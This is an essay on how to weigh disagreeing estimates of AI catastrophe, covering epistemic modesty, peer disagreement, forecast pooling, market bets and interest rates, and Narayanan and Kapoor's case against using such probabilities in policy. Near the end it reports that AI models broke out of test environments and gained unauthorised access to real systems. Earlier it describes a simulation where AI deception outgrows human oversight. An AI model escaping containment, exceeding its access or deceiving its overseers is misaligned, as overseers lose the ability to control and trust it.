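In *Are Disagreements Honest?* (2004), the economists Tyler Cowen and Robin Hanson argued that different priors rarely justify a disagreement about facts. Someone who learns that she leans toward pessimism because of her genes or upbringing has no reason to think her starting point better than another person's. Cowen and Hanson concluded that most people who knowingly disagree are deceiving themselves, because each thinks he is the better judge and few have good grounds for thinking so.

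In 2023, Cowen called every specific scenario distant, while Alexander put the danger at 33%. By the standard of Cowen's own paper, each should have moved some way toward the other's view, so asking only one side to be modest applies the theory selectively.

Yudkowsky described and rejected this demand for compromise in *The Modesty Argument*, a blog post from December 2006. As he described it, people who still disagree about a question of fact after discussing their reasons should each move toward the other until they agree. He objected that a biologist has no reason to meet a creationist halfway, even if the creationist is just as confident. Defenders of modesty ask how the biologist can know that she isn't the deluded one. Yudkowsky has answered that dreamers often believe they are awake, but that this gives people who are awake no reason to doubt it.

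Yudkowsky made the argument at length in his book *Inadequate Equilibria* (2017), which attacks what he calls modest epistemology. He thinks a rule of self-doubt does the most harm to careful people, who need it least, because they obey it and give up correct opinions while cranks ignore it. He suggests asking instead whether anyone would gain by finding and correcting an error. Investors who notice that a share is too cheap can get rich, so an amateur should rarely expect to beat the market. But nobody at the Bank of Japan stood to gain by correcting its monetary policy, which he and some economists thought was far too tight. Japan's economy improved after the Bank changed course, and he took this as support for his judgement.

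By this test, the researchers' median is closer to the Bank of Japan's policy than to a share price. Researchers build their careers on published results, and nobody rewards them for an accurate estimate of the chance of extinction. This is a good reason to trust the 10% less, but it doesn't give Ruth a reason to trust herself more, because nobody rewards her for accuracy either.

Gregory Lewis, a doctor and researcher, replied to such arguments in *In defence of epistemic modesty* (2017). He advises people to keep two credences. A person's credence "by my lights" reflects how the arguments strike her. For her all-things-considered credence, she treats that impression as one opinion among those of everyone equally well placed to judge. Lewis thinks she should act on her all-things-considered credence but can still state and defend her own impression.

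When people report their own impressions, and not only their all-things-considered credences, their community has separate opinions to combine. This answers the worry that modest people would stop thinking and copy one another's mistakes. If everyone reports only an all-things-considered credence, one person's error can spread through the community and come back to her as confirmation. The AI Impacts surveys don't show which kind of credence respondents gave. Some, like Carlsmith with his 5% estimate, had presumably already allowed for other people's views, so averaging their answers counts some opinions more than once.

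Lewis's position also meets the comparison with dreaming. A crank feels as sure as the biologist does, so feeling right can't show which of them is the crank. The biologist can point to evidence that doesn't depend on her feelings, such as her field's record of predictions. Ruth has much less evidence of this kind for her prediction about superhuman AI, and so do the people who think it will be harmless.

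### Epistemic peers

Philosophers have argued over a simpler version of the problem, in which two people know that they are epistemic peers. In David Christensen's 2007 example, two friends who are equally good at mental arithmetic work out each person's share of a restaurant bill, and one gets $43 while the other gets $45. Neither has any reason to think the other made the mistake, so each should become much less confident. In the same year, Adam Elga defended the more general equal-weight view, on which a person should give a peer's opinion as much weight as her own.

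Thomas Kelly objected that this rule ignores the evidence that the two people started with. Suppose the evidence supports a credence of 0.2, and one peer reads it correctly while the other misreads it and arrives at 0.8. On the equal-weight view, both should move to 0.5. Kelly thinks the quality of their reasoning should still count. His objection is correct about what the evidence supports, but it is hard to use, because the peer who misread the evidence will also think it supports her credence.

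Another objection is that the rule would make people spineless, unable to hold a view on any contested question. Elga answered that real disputes are rarely between peers in his sense. Two people who disagree about abortion usually disagree about many related questions too, so each thinks the other is unreliable on the whole subject. The same is largely true of LeCun and Yampolskiy.

Elga's answer makes it easy to dismiss anyone who disagrees. Christensen's remedy is to judge a person's reliability on grounds that don't depend on the disputed conclusion. If a friend says each share of the bill is $450, more than the whole table spent, common sense is enough to tell that she is wrong without redoing the arithmetic. But if she says $45, it would be unfair to reject her answer merely because one's own was $43.

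Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honour, for their work on neural networks. They pass Christensen's test because they are about equally expert on any grounds that don't presuppose an answer about catastrophe. Grey and Segerie list Hinton's estimate of the risk as 10% to 20%, Bengio's as 20% and LeCun's as below 0.01%.

### Combining three opinions

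Suppose that three peers put the probability of an AI catastrophe at 0.1%, 10% and 90%. A modest person who has no reason to trust any of them more than the others has several ways to combine their opinions. The median is 10%. The mean is (0.001 + 0.1 + 0.9)/3, or about 33%. She can also convert each probability p into odds, p/(1 − p), and take the geometric mean of the three:

(1/999 × 1/9 × 9)^(1/3) ≈ 0.1, which is a probability of about 9%.

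The odds of the 10% peer and the 90% peer cancel, and only the cube root of 1/999 remains.

The mean is the right choice if she thinks that one of the three is exactly right and has no idea which, since it follows from the rule for doubting one's own argument. The advantage of geometric pooling is that the result is the same whether the peers update on new evidence before or after she combines their estimates. Evidence that is twice as likely if the world is heading for catastrophe as if it is not doubles the pooled odds from 0.1 to 0.2 in either order. With the mean, she gets 50% if she averages before updating and 38% if the peers update first.

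None of the three results is close to zero or to certainty. The peer who starts at 90% has to lower that estimate a lot, and the peer who starts at 0.1% has to multiply his by at least 90. Leila can use this argument to lower Ruth's estimate only if she accepts that it would also raise a confident sceptic's.

Yudkowsky's 2006 post gave an argument for averaging forecasts. A logarithmic scoring rule scores a forecast by the logarithm of the probability it gave to what actually happened. Under this rule, the average forecast always scores better than the forecasters do on average. If the catastrophe happens, the three peers score −3.1 on average and their mean forecast scores −1.1. If it doesn't, the figures are −0.8 and −0.4. But the most accurate peer still scores worse by averaging. If there is no catastrophe, the peer who gave it a 0.1% chance would have scored almost exactly 0 alone. Averaging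 is therefore a good policy unless the forecaster can tell which peer is best.

Other sets of opinions do give low figures:

| Opinions | Mean | Median | Pooled odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1%, 10%, 90% | 33% | 10% | 9% |
| 0.0001%, 10%, 90% | 33% | 10% | 1% |
| 0.1%, 0.1%, 10% | 3.4% | 0.1% | 0.5% |
| Nine at 0.1%, one at 90% | 9% | 0.1% | 0.25% |
| Hinton 15%, Bengio 20%, LeCun 0.01% | 12% | 15% | 1.6% |

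A modest person gets a low figure if nearly all her peers give low figures, as with asteroids and other natural dangers, where the tournament's superforecasters and experts agreed on 0.004%. She also gets one if she pools the odds and one peer is extremely confident that the risk is low, because an estimate of one in a million pulls the result down much more than one of 0.1%. A single answer of exactly 0% makes the pooled odds zero, and a single answer of 100% makes them infinite. Some researchers answered 0% and others 100%, so this method can't be used on their answers without first changing some of them.

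The remaining way to get a low figure is to deny that the worried people are peers, for instance by trusting only the superforecasters, as Leila did. That can be justified, but only by an argument about who is reliable on this question, because the disagreement alone doesn't show whom to trust.

### Deferring to Yudkowsky

In 2022 Yudkowsky, the most prominent pessimist, wrote that humanity was almost certain to lose control of AI and die, and some readers became more worried because he was so sure. In *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*, Garfinkel addressed people who trusted Yudkowsky's judgement rather than checking his arguments. He thought they should trust it less, because Yudkowsky's record of dramatic predictions about technology was mixed at best.

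As a young man, Yudkowsky expected nanotechnology to threaten humanity with extinction by about 2010. He also thought his own small organisation might build AGI around then. In a 2008 debate with Hanson, he argued that a single small project might suddenly leap ahead of the rest of the world, possibly without much computing power. Since then, large companies have made steady progress using enormous amounts of computing power.

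The effect of Garfinkel's argument on a reader depends on how much she was deferring to Yudkowsky. Grey and Segerie list Yudkowsky's estimate as more than 95%. Suppose she would otherwise put the danger at 10%, and she treats his estimate as 95% and gives it a weight of 0.4. Her credence is then 44%. If Garfinkel persuades her to cut the weight to 0.1, it falls to about 19%, and if she stops deferring, it returns to 10%. It can't go lower, because even a record bad enough to make his opinion worthless as evidence wouldn't support the opposite opinion. A reader who found Yudkowsky's arguments convincing on their merits has reason to change her credence only to the extent that his confidence had influenced it.

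Some readers objected to the choice of examples. The list was mostly failures, several of them from Yudkowsky's teens and early twenties, and he had long since disowned much of what he wrote then. It gave little weight to his warnings about AI, which came many years before most experts took the subject seriously. This complaint is fair, and much like Alexander's about the coffee example. Garfinkel's stronger examples are the ones about AI itself, where Yudkowsky's early views still shape his conclusion. Yudkowsky disputes the lesson of the Hanson debate in particular, because he thinks simple, general learning methods have gone further than he predicted, and much further than Hanson predicted.

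Richard Ngo objected to Garfinkel's whole approach, which he thought treated deference as a way to get better numbers for a fixed list of questions. In Ngo's view, other people's new ideas are usually more valuable than their estimates, and a few thinkers produce new ideas far more often than everyone else. He thought most people in effective altruism should give Yudkowsky's views more weight, because hindsight makes it easy to forget how hard it was to come up with the arguments about AI risk. His argument is a good reason to read Yudkowsky carefully and consider his worries when making plans, but it gives less support to Yudkowsky's 95% estimate, because someone can be the first to notice a danger and still misjudge its size.

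In 2021 Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano compared their expectations of AI progress. Yudkowsky gave at least a 16% chance that an AI system would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by the end of 2025, and Christiano, who expected smoother progress, gave 8%. AI systems achieved gold-medal results in July 2025, which favours Yudkowsky by about 2 to 1. A reader who had trusted the two men's judgement equally should now put the chance that Yudkowsky is the better guide to the pace of AI at about two in three. The results are much weaker evidence about whether people will keep control of AI systems.

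## Cowen's demand for a model and a market bet

Leila has now cited superforecasters, famous scientists and surveys of researchers, and Ruth can always reply that these are the wrong people to ask. Tyler Cowen has proposed two tests that don't depend on choosing whom to ask. He says people who predict catastrophe should turn their argument into a formal model and get a journal to publish it, and should bet on their prediction in the financial markets. He thinks their failure to do either is a reason to doubt them.

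### The EconTalk challenge

Cowen made the first demand, for a model, in the spring of 2023 on EconTalk, Russ Roberts's podcast. The show's summary, which Cowen (2023) shared in *My Russ Roberts podcast on AI risk*, says that the worriers need to make a more convincing case. In the interview, as quoted in *Tyler Cowen’s challenge to develop an ‘actual mathematical model’ for AI X-Risk*, Cowen said he had asked many well-informed people for "any actual mathematical model of this process" and concluded that after about 20 years of serious discussion "there isn't a single model done". He said that with Covid and climate change, people can look at a model, decide whether they like it and check it against data.

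Economists had modelled existential risk before then. *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (Chow, Halperin and Mazlish, 2023) describes a 2020 model by Leopold Aschenbrenner in which a society can invest in consuming more or in staying alive. The danger rises at first, then falls as people get richer, because they gain less from extra consumption and care more about surviving. But Aschenbrenner modelled dangerous technology in general, and Cowen wanted a model of how AI in particular would end the world.

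One reader of the challenge built a simulation in which AI systems become better aligned at first, then rapidly worse once their skill at deception exceeds people's ability to oversee them. The reader sent it to Cowen, who reportedly found it cool but not actual evidence. That was fair, since the reader had chosen the assumptions that produced this result and called the model too simple to count as strong evidence. Someone else suggested Carlsmith's six-premise argument, which multiplies judged probabilities for each step without modelling how any step happens.

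Another commenter thought that any mathematical model would be a "pretense of knowledge", Friedrich Hayek's phrase for economists' claims to more precision than their subject allowed. Cowen had cited Hayek himself and had argued that nobody can foresee the longer-term effects of a radical technology. If he was right, nobody could write the model he asked for. People also take some dangers seriously without a model of the whole process. They worry about nuclear war, for example, although physicists can model a nuclear explosion but nobody has an equation for whether a government will start a war.

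Journals have since published something close to what he wanted. In 2024 the economist Charles Jones published "The AI Dilemma", a model that weighs economic growth against existential risk, in *American Economic Review: Insights*. *The Economics of p(doom)* similarly calculates how much risk people should accept in return for faster growth. Its results are extremely sensitive to how much people dislike risk, but even under fairly conservative assumptions it finds that society spends far too little on AI safety. Both models need the probability of catastrophe as an input, so Ruth can't use either to check whether her estimate is too high.

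The missing model was therefore weak evidence in the first place. Suppose Leila gives an AI catastrophe a 20% chance. She thinks there is a 20% chance that economists would have published a model by now if the danger is real, and a 5% chance if it isn't. Finding no model should then lower her estimate to about 17%, and finding one should raise it to 50%. But Jones's article shouldn't raise anyone's estimate that much, because he could have written it even if AI were harmless. The chances of a model being published with and without the danger must therefore be nearly equal, so the lack of a model should barely change her estimate.

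### Peer review after "AI 2027"

Cowen renewed the demand in 2025, after the AI Futures Project published "AI 2027", a detailed scenario in which AI soon surpasses people. A blogger called titotal wrote a long critique of the forecasting model behind it. Cowen recommended the critique as excellent in a post titled "Modeling errors in AI doom circles" and took it to show that the forecasters should have submitted their work to a journal.

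There is a good case for peer review. Referees would have looked for errors before publication, whereas most people who read the scenario will never read the critique. Few readers can check pages of technical supplements, and many will assume that so much detail must be sound. But journals are slow, AI is changing quickly, and titotal found the faults without a journal's help. Forecasters can use both kinds of scrutiny.

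Errors in a forecast of when powerful AI will arrive matter to p(doom), but a reader who trusts the model less because of them should only move back toward the estimate she would hold without it. Flaws in a model that predicts fast progress aren't evidence that progress will be slow. A referee could also have caught the errors, but couldn't have confirmed the forecasters' guesses about how AI research will go.

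### Bets on the end of the world

A direct bet on extinction can't work. If Ruth bets Piotr $100 that AI will kill everyone by 2040 and she is right, she won't be alive to collect. She can only lose money, however sure she is.

The economist Bryan Caplan avoids this by paying first. In *Another End-of-the-World Bet*, Caplan (2026) reports that he gave Greg Colburn $250, and that Colburn will pay back $500, adjusted for inflation, if the world hasn't ended by January 1, 2030. Caplan made a similar bet with Eliezer Yudkowsky in 2017.

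Colburn comes out ahead on average only if the chance of extinction by that date is above 50%. Someone who puts it at 30% should refuse the bet, even though a 30% chance of extinction is terrifying. The payment is also effectively a loan. Doubling the money in less than four years amounts to an interest rate of more than 19% a year above inflation, and a bank loan would also go unpaid if the world ended. Anyone who can borrow from a bank at a lower rate should do that instead, whatever her p(doom).

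Caplan says that people who took their pessimism seriously would borrow massively to enjoy their final years, and that he has never met a pessimist who claims to do so. But borrowing helps only those who spend the money before the end, and survivors have to repay it. A person who gives extinction a 20% chance within ten years has, by their own estimate, an 80% chance of having to repay the loan. Small prepaid bets can show that someone is sincere, but they can't measure a moderate p(doom).

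### Cowen's advice to buy puts

Cowen wants people who worry about AI catastrophe to bet against the stock market. Marginal Revolution's *Mistakes in financial economics* (2026) quotes the journalist Tom Chivers, who thinks AI will most likely boost the economy enormously but might kill everyone. Betting against shares would lose money in the first case and be pointless in the second. Cowen replied that worriers could keep their shares and spend $5,000 or $10,000 a year on put options far "out of the money". A put is a right to sell at a fixed price, and these would pay only if the market fell a long way. He thinks many of the bad scenarios include a panic well before everyone dies, when the owner could sell the puts at a large profit.

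This answers Chivers's objection, but it suits fewer worriers than Cowen supposes. Suppose a put costs $5 and pays $100 if the market halves within a year, and the chance of that happening for reasons unrelated to AI is 4%. Suppose also that the buyer gives AI a 10% chance of killing everyone in the next 30 years, or about 0.35% a year. If half of those scenarios include a crash in time for her to collect, the put is worth about $4.18 to her, less than it costs. Even if she gives AI a 45% chance over 30 years, or about 2% a year, the put is worth only about $5, so she breaks even. She might still want it as insurance, but then her decision depends on how she feels about insurance as well as on her p(doom).

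Cowen suspects that people who warn of AI catastrophe but won't buy the puts know deep down that AI "really won't be that bad". Even if he is right, their private doubts are no evidence that AI is safe, just as a doctor's smoking is no evidence that smoking is safe. Those doubts should matter only to people who became worried because the warners seemed so sure.

### Why expected extinction would raise interest rates

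A more serious version of the argument relies on the prices that all investors set together. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish made it on the Effective Altruism Forum in January 2023, using the real interest rate (the rate after inflation). They reasoned that people who expect to be dead have no reason to save and people who expect to be rich have little reason to, so in either case borrowers have to offer more interest to attract savings.

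The formula follows from one person's decision about whether to save another dollar for a year. She consumes c this year and expects that to grow at a rate g. An extra dollar is worth less to her the richer she is, and economists usually set its value at c^(−γ), where γ is her risk aversion. She values next year slightly less than this year, by a proportion ρ, her time preference. She also expects humanity to go extinct before then with probability h, the yearly extinction hazard. At a real interest rate r, she keeps saving until the dollar she gives up is worth exactly as much as the return she expects:

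c^(−γ) = (1 + r)(1 − ρ)(1 − h)[c(1 + g)]^(−γ)

Dividing both sides by c^(−γ), taking logarithms and using the fact that ln(1 + x) is close to x when x is small gives

r ≈ ρ + h + γg.

With time preference of 1%, growth of 1.8% and risk aversion of 1, the rate is 2.8%. If investors came to expect an extinction hazard of 2% a year and growth three points higher, the rate would rise by 2 + 1 × 3 = 5 points, to 7.8%.

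A hazard of 2% a year amounts to a 45% chance of extinction within 30 years. The AI researchers' median of 10%, spread over the same period and treated as if it were all extinction, would add only about a third of a point, which nobody could pick out from the ordinary movements of interest rates. The formula is much more sensitive to explosive growth. Chow and colleagues assumed that transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world as much as the industrial revolution did, would either kill everyone or raise growth to 30% a year. These are their estimates of how much various forecasts should add to the 30-year real rate:

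| Chance of transformative AI | Points added to the rate |
|---|---|
| 10% by 2043 | 0.5 |
| 20% by 2043 | 1.1 |
| 45% by 2043 | about 3 |
| 50% by 2032 | 6.5 |
| 50% by 2027 | 13.0 |

Chow and colleagues assumed a 15% chance of extinction if transformative AI arrives. With the 45% forecast, changing that chance from zero to 100% raised the predicted interest rate only from 5.8% to 6.3%. Interest rates can therefore show whether investors expect transformative AI soon, but they show little about whether investors expect to survive it. The actual 30-year rate in America was 1.6% at the end of 2022, and Chow and colleagues concluded that investors thought transformative AI was very unlikely within ten years.

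To check the theory, they compared the yields of inflation-linked bonds in America, Britain, Australia and Canada with later economic growth, and found that higher rates came before faster growth. In the later paper, Chow and colleagues found the same link with expected growth, using forecasts from 89 countries. They have no direct evidence about extinction, so they rely on studies of individuals. In Malawi, people saved more and spent more on education after a new AIDS treatment lengthened their lives. People who learned early that they carried the gene for Huntington's disease, which shortens life, were 30 percentage points less likely to finish college. These findings support the mechanism, but no country in the data has grown at close to 30% a year, so the larger figures in the table rest on the theory.

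### Rates since 2022

In *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (Mercatus Center, 2026), Halperin noted that the 30-year real interest rate was 2.75% by March 2026, the highest in 20 or 25 years. He still thought this was far below what investors would demand if they expected explosive growth or extinction. If AI caused the entire rise since 2022, about 1.15 percentage points, that rise would correspond to roughly a 20% chance of transformative AI by 2043.

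AI probably wasn't responsible for all of the rise in the long-run real rate. Estimates of that rate had risen by roughly one point since 2020, but Christensen and Rudebusch (2026), in *Can Fiscal, AI, or Monetary News Explain the Rise in r*?*, found that they fell by a total of 0.23 to 0.35 points in the days around major AI releases. This method would miss any news about AI that reached investors gradually, through company results and everyday use.

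Andrews and Farboodi (2026), in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, examined 30 release dates between November 2022 and December 2025 and also found that long-term yields fell, by more than a tenth of a percentage point at some maturities. The drops came mostly around the 17 releases after which forecasters on Metaculus expected general AI sooner. In the simplest model, with a risk aversion of 2, an average release lowered either investors' forecast of yearly growth by about 0.05 points or their estimate of the yearly probability of an extreme outcome, such as extinction or limitless abundance, by about 0.1 points. The second reading can't fully explain the drops, because thirty such changes would add up to about 3 points, more than the entire real rate at the end of 2022. Andrews and Farboodi also suggest other explanations, such as that AI enriches people who save a lot or makes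 American government debt safer. If they are right, good news about AI can lower rates, and a low rate is weaker evidence that investors don't expect transformative AI.

### Reasons to doubt the market

By Yudkowsky's own test, bond investors should be hard to beat, because anyone who spots a mistake in bond prices can profit by correcting it. Chow and colleagues estimated that a three-point rise in long-term rates would move about $1 trillion in American government bonds alone. They reported that Paul Christiano had written about betting against 30-year bonds. A fund of the kind they suggested betting against loses about 20% of its value for each point that rates rise. The increase up to March 2026 would therefore have brought a gain of roughly 23% before interest and costs, but rates probably rose for reasons that have little to do with AI.

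Few traders hold Ruth's view, and those who do may not have enough money to move the market. In principle a few well-funded investors could move it, but a fund manager whose prediction for 2040 is right can still lose her clients by 2030. Chow and colleagues accept that the market could move the wrong way in the short term and force someone out of the bet before it corrects, or that a sudden takeover could leave it no time to correct. They think the second case requires both a very fast takeover and very inattentive investors. They recommend that people who expect that case borrow now, for instance to fund AI safety work, since this doesn't depend on the market ever correcting.

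Prices may also be slow to reflect events without precedent. Chow and colleagues note that investors seem to have worked out which firm was responsible for the *Challenger* disaster before anyone announced it. In 1954 lithium producers' shares soared after hydrogen bomb tests, although the government was keeping the use of lithium secret. But in both cases the event had already happened, and somebody knew the answer. A closer comparison is an essay from February 2026 that imagined AI destroying white-collar jobs and, with them, consumer demand. Some people credited it with a fall in the stock market. Halperin doubted its economics but took the episode as a sign of how far ahead investors look. The episode also suggests that investors hadn't already considered the essay's scenario, or that a weak argument can move prices.

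Nicholas Decker, a writer quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025), objects to the growth term. If AI makes future goods much better, a dollar will buy more happiness later than now, and people may save more. Chow and colleagues grant that this could cancel the effect of growth but not that of extinction. People who expected a disaster to leave them alive but poor would also save more, pushing rates down, so the test works for extinction but not for every outcome that counts toward p(doom).

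How much low interest rates should reduce someone's p(doom) depends on how far she trusts investors. Suppose she thinks transformative AI has a 50% chance of arriving within 30 years and a 20% chance of ending in catastrophe if it does, so her p(doom) is 10%. If she thinks there is a 50% chance that investors would have noticed by now if it were coming, low rates should reduce her 50% to 33% and her p(doom) to about 7%. If she is 90% sure they would have noticed, her p(doom) should fall to about 2%.

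### The exchange in autumn 2026

Some people who worry about AI catastrophe do invest in line with their beliefs, by buying shares. The podcaster Liron Shapira, whose p(doom) is 50%, describes an "Icarus curve" in *I Raised an AI Investor's P(Doom) Live On Air* (Shapira, 2026), in which AI will be the best thing that ever happened to the economy until it stops following people's instructions. Someone who expects that should own shares while the curve is rising.

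In October Shapira answered Cowen with a "doomer" valuation of the American stock market, which matched its actual price of about 20 times expected yearly profits. A simple formula shows how that can happen. If companies pay out all their profits, which grow at a rate G, investors would want a return R in a safe world, and the yearly extinction hazard is h, then shares are worth 1/(R + h − G) times yearly profits. With R at 7%, growth of 2% and no hazard, this is 20. With growth of 7% and a hazard of 5%, it is also 20. The two forecasts therefore imply the same share prices, but they imply different interest rates. In the earlier formula, the extra growth and the hazard would together add ten points to the real rate when risk aversion is 1. Shapira titled the next part of the discussion "Interest Rates: Where Cowen Has Me".

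Hindustan Times' *You can't trade your way through the AI apocalypse*, a column from September, sympathised with Cowen's call for accountability but found the bets hard to place. Investors already pay for protection against milder dangers. Shares in the cyber-security firm CrowdStrike had more than doubled in six months, partly because of fears of AI hacking. Insurers, however, have been excluding damage caused by generative AI from their policies because they don't know how to price it, while Tom finds the same ignorance reassuring.

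In 2026 Cowen signed a statement, discussed on a Cato Institute podcast, that AI may become radically more powerful within ten years and could bring untold riches as well as large-scale job losses. Today's interest rates are evidence against riches on that scale for the same reason that they are evidence against extinction, so the market objection applies to his own forecast too.

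## Narayanan and Kapoor on probabilities in policy

Cowen wanted models and market prices to show that Ruth's credence is too high. Tom could leave her credence alone and argue that a government should give it little weight, because nobody can check the number or defend it to people who doubt it. The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made this case in July 2024 in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*. They objected that people hear a percentage and assume that some tested method produced it. When they republished the essay in autumn 2026, they wrote in a new introduction that the estimates had become no more rigorous. They didn't accuse anyone of meaning to mislead, and they didn't expect AI safety advocates to stop quoting probabilities. They were writing for the people who receive the numbers, especially policymakers.

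Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that the published estimates of the probability of AI catastrophe are too high, and they call the AI safety community alarmist, but they never say that a catastrophe is unlikely. They give no figure of their own and write that nobody can know for sure. They don't object to academics making such forecasts or to companies using them privately. They also largely agree with Scott Alexander, who defended giving probabilities to one-off events in Astral Codex Ten's *In Continued Defense Of Non-Frequentist Probabilities*. Liron Shapira was therefore mostly wrong to accuse them, in Doom Debates' *P(Doom) Estimates Shouldn't Inform Policy??* (2024), of misunderstanding how credences work. They accept that Ruth may have a credence but deny that a government may use it to restrict people.

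### Three ways to support a number

Narayanan and Kapoor think a forecaster can try to convince a sceptic by induction, by deduction or by asking the sceptic to trust her judgement.

Induction means estimating a probability from similar past cases. Insurers estimate a driver's risk from the accidents of similar drivers, and choosing a different group of drivers might change the answer by 20%, which insurers can tolerate. Political events are harder to estimate this way, but Tetlock has argued that even a Greek exit from the euro, which looked unique in 2015, belonged to wider classes such as failed negotiations and forced changes of currency. Narayanan and Kapoor consider human extinction from AI far more unusual than that. People have compared it to animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and deadly accidents, but in their view none of these shows whether anyone will build superintelligent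 AI or lose control of it. If they are right, sceptics of AI catastrophe can't rely on the record of past inventions either.

Deduction means calculating the answer from a trusted model. Narayanan and Kapoor's example of success is asteroid risk. Astronomers can extrapolate from thousands of recorded small impacts to the frequency of large ones, and physicists can use nuclear test data to work out how large an impact would have to be to darken the sky and ruin the world's farming. For AI, people have tried to predict how much computing power AGI will need by assuming it will need about as much as a human brain. Narayanan and Kapoor find this much shakier than the asteroid model, and it doesn't address whether people would keep control of AGI.

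That leaves judgement, which varies widely between people. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, a quarter of the AI experts put the probability of extinction from AI at 12% or more, while a quarter of the superforecasters put it at 0.12% or less. Narayanan and Kapoor read the participants' written reasons and found the kind of speculation that anyone might offer, such as the idea that an AI might cool the planet to make its computers run faster and accidentally kill everyone.

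They add that a careful forecaster must allow for the chance that her model is wrong, and that no model can supply that chance, so her final figure is always a guess. This argument proves too much, because it also applies to the asteroid estimate. The guess does little harm there, since life has survived on Earth for so long that the estimate she falls back on if her model is wrong is tiny. For AI, almost the whole figure depends on the guess. This is a difference of degree, and a policymaker can take it into account without discarding the figure.

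### How many cases it would take

Leila would answer that we should trust whoever has the best track record. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that we can't tell from a track record who is good at estimating very rare events.

Suppose one forecaster gives each of a long series of unrelated dangers a 1% chance of happening, and another gives each of them 0.1%. Every danger that fails to happen favours the lower forecast by 0.999 to 0.99, or about 1.009 to 1, so it takes 331 of them in a row to favour it by 20 to 1. A single danger that does happen favours the higher forecast by 10 to 1, which cancels about 254 uneventful cases. An observer who wants no more than a 5% chance of picking the wrong forecaster, whichever of them is right, needs about 630 cases. She should pick the 1% forecaster if at least three of the dangers happen. The same test needs more cases as the estimates get smaller, even though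 one estimate is always ten times the other:

| Estimates to tell apart | Resolved cases needed |
|---|---|
| 50% and 5% | 11 |
| 10% and 1% | 61 |
| 1% and 0.1% | about 630 |
| 0.1% and 0.01% | about 6,300 |

Nobody has 630 resolved cases that resemble an AI catastrophe.

Narayanan and Kapoor give another example that requires far more forecasts. One forecaster knows the true probability of every event, and the other knows it too but never forecasts below 1%. If the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, they calculate that each would have to make about a hundred million forecasts for a 95% chance that the better forecaster gets the better logarithmic score, and about a trillion with the Brier score, which squares the errors. So many are needed mainly because the two people forecast different events, so luck on ordinary questions hides the tiny difference between them. If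 both forecast the same events, luck affects them almost equally, and roughly 100,000 forecasts are enough with either score. Only about 1,000 of these would concern events less likely than 1%. That is still too many for a person, though perhaps not for an AI forecaster, and success on those events would not show whether the skill carries over to AI catastrophe.

They also suspect that scoring rules push estimates up. Someone who gives a probability of zero to an event that then happens gets an infinitely bad logarithmic score. Suppose a forecaster thinks the danger is equally likely to be 0.01%, 0.1% or 10%. She gets the best expected score by reporting the mean, about 3.4%, although Narayanan and Kapoor think the median, 0.1%, might better express what she believes. But the mean is her credence, by the same rule that combines an argument with its fallback estimate. If each figure is right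 a third of the time, the catastrophe happens about 3.4% of the time, so the scoring rule hasn't inflated her estimate.

Narayanan and Kapoor do want governments to use forecasts of AI milestones, because those questions get resolved and forecasters can build track records. In 2024 forecasters on Metaculus put the chance of "human-machine intelligence parity" before 2040 at 96%. Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that if they believed this, they would favour making the safe transition to AGI a global priority. They didn't believe it, because the question defined parity by exam results, which reveal little about whether AI can do people's jobs. Exams are no longer the main evidence, since by September 2026 people were using AI to solve mathematical problems that had been open for decades (Los Angeles Times, *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?*, 2026). By Narayanan and Kapoor's own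 standard, a trustworthy forecast of real parity would justify a good deal of policy without any estimate of p(doom).

### What a government may act on

The political part of the argument has this form:

1. A state should not limit people's freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject.
2. A high probability of AI catastrophe is such a belief, because nobody can justify the number to a sceptic.
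3. Therefore a state should not limit people's freedom because of that number.

The argument is valid, and none of its premises are about how dangerous AI is. Tom's earlier argument lacked a claim about how institutions ought to make decisions, and line 1 supplies it. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that someone who offers odds on the Kentucky Derby doesn't have to explain them, but an official who acts on a forecast has to explain it to the public. They think this explanation matters most when a policy is expensive and burdens some people more than others. A ban on releasing AI models openly, for example, would burden the people and companies who benefit from open models.

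Ruth can accept line 1 and use it against AI companies. People who build very powerful systems expose everyone else to whatever danger the systems carry, and reasonable people also reject the belief that this danger is acceptable. Carissa Véliz, who doubts the forecasts, told The Irish Times that the people who bear most of the risk don't make the decisions, and she compared the executives to bankers in the 2008 financial crisis.

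Narayanan and Kapoor would answer that the burden of proof lies on whoever wants to restrict freedom, which is why they discuss biases that make estimates too high and leave aside biases that make them too low. But states don't always place the burden there. For example, a developer has to show an inspector that a block of flats will stand before anyone moves in. Whether the same rule should apply to building superintelligent AI depends partly on how dangerous it is, so the principle can't keep the question of danger out of politics entirely.

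Line 2 also covers only the number. Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) reports that in the summer of 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic announced, about a week apart, that their models had broken out of test environments and gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. A government could cite those incidents to justify a rule about testing, and a sceptic could check them.

Public opinion gives Ruth some support. Mowshowitz's *The AI Preference Cascade Reaches Farther* quotes the pollster David Shor's finding that 64% of voters thought it very or somewhat likely that AI could threaten humanity's survival. A majority can still hold a belief that reasonable people reject, and the principle exists partly to protect minorities when that happens. But the poll makes it harder to describe a restriction as one that a few experts forced on everyone else. It doesn't show that voters would accept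 much sacrifice, since AI ranked only 22nd among the 39 issues Shor asked about.

### Hubinger's 10%

A public dispute over one probability estimate prompted the essay's republication. On September 8, 2026, Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic, announced on X that he was leaving the industry. He accused both companies of racing toward self-improving superintelligence and gambling with people's lives. His posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, Fortune reported. Coxon wrote that the people building AI believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, but he gave no probability. The next day, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, agreed with Coxon and put the chance of AI killing all humans at ">10% within the next decade" (Stanciuc, 2026, *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*).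 He added that Anthropic didn't yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence.

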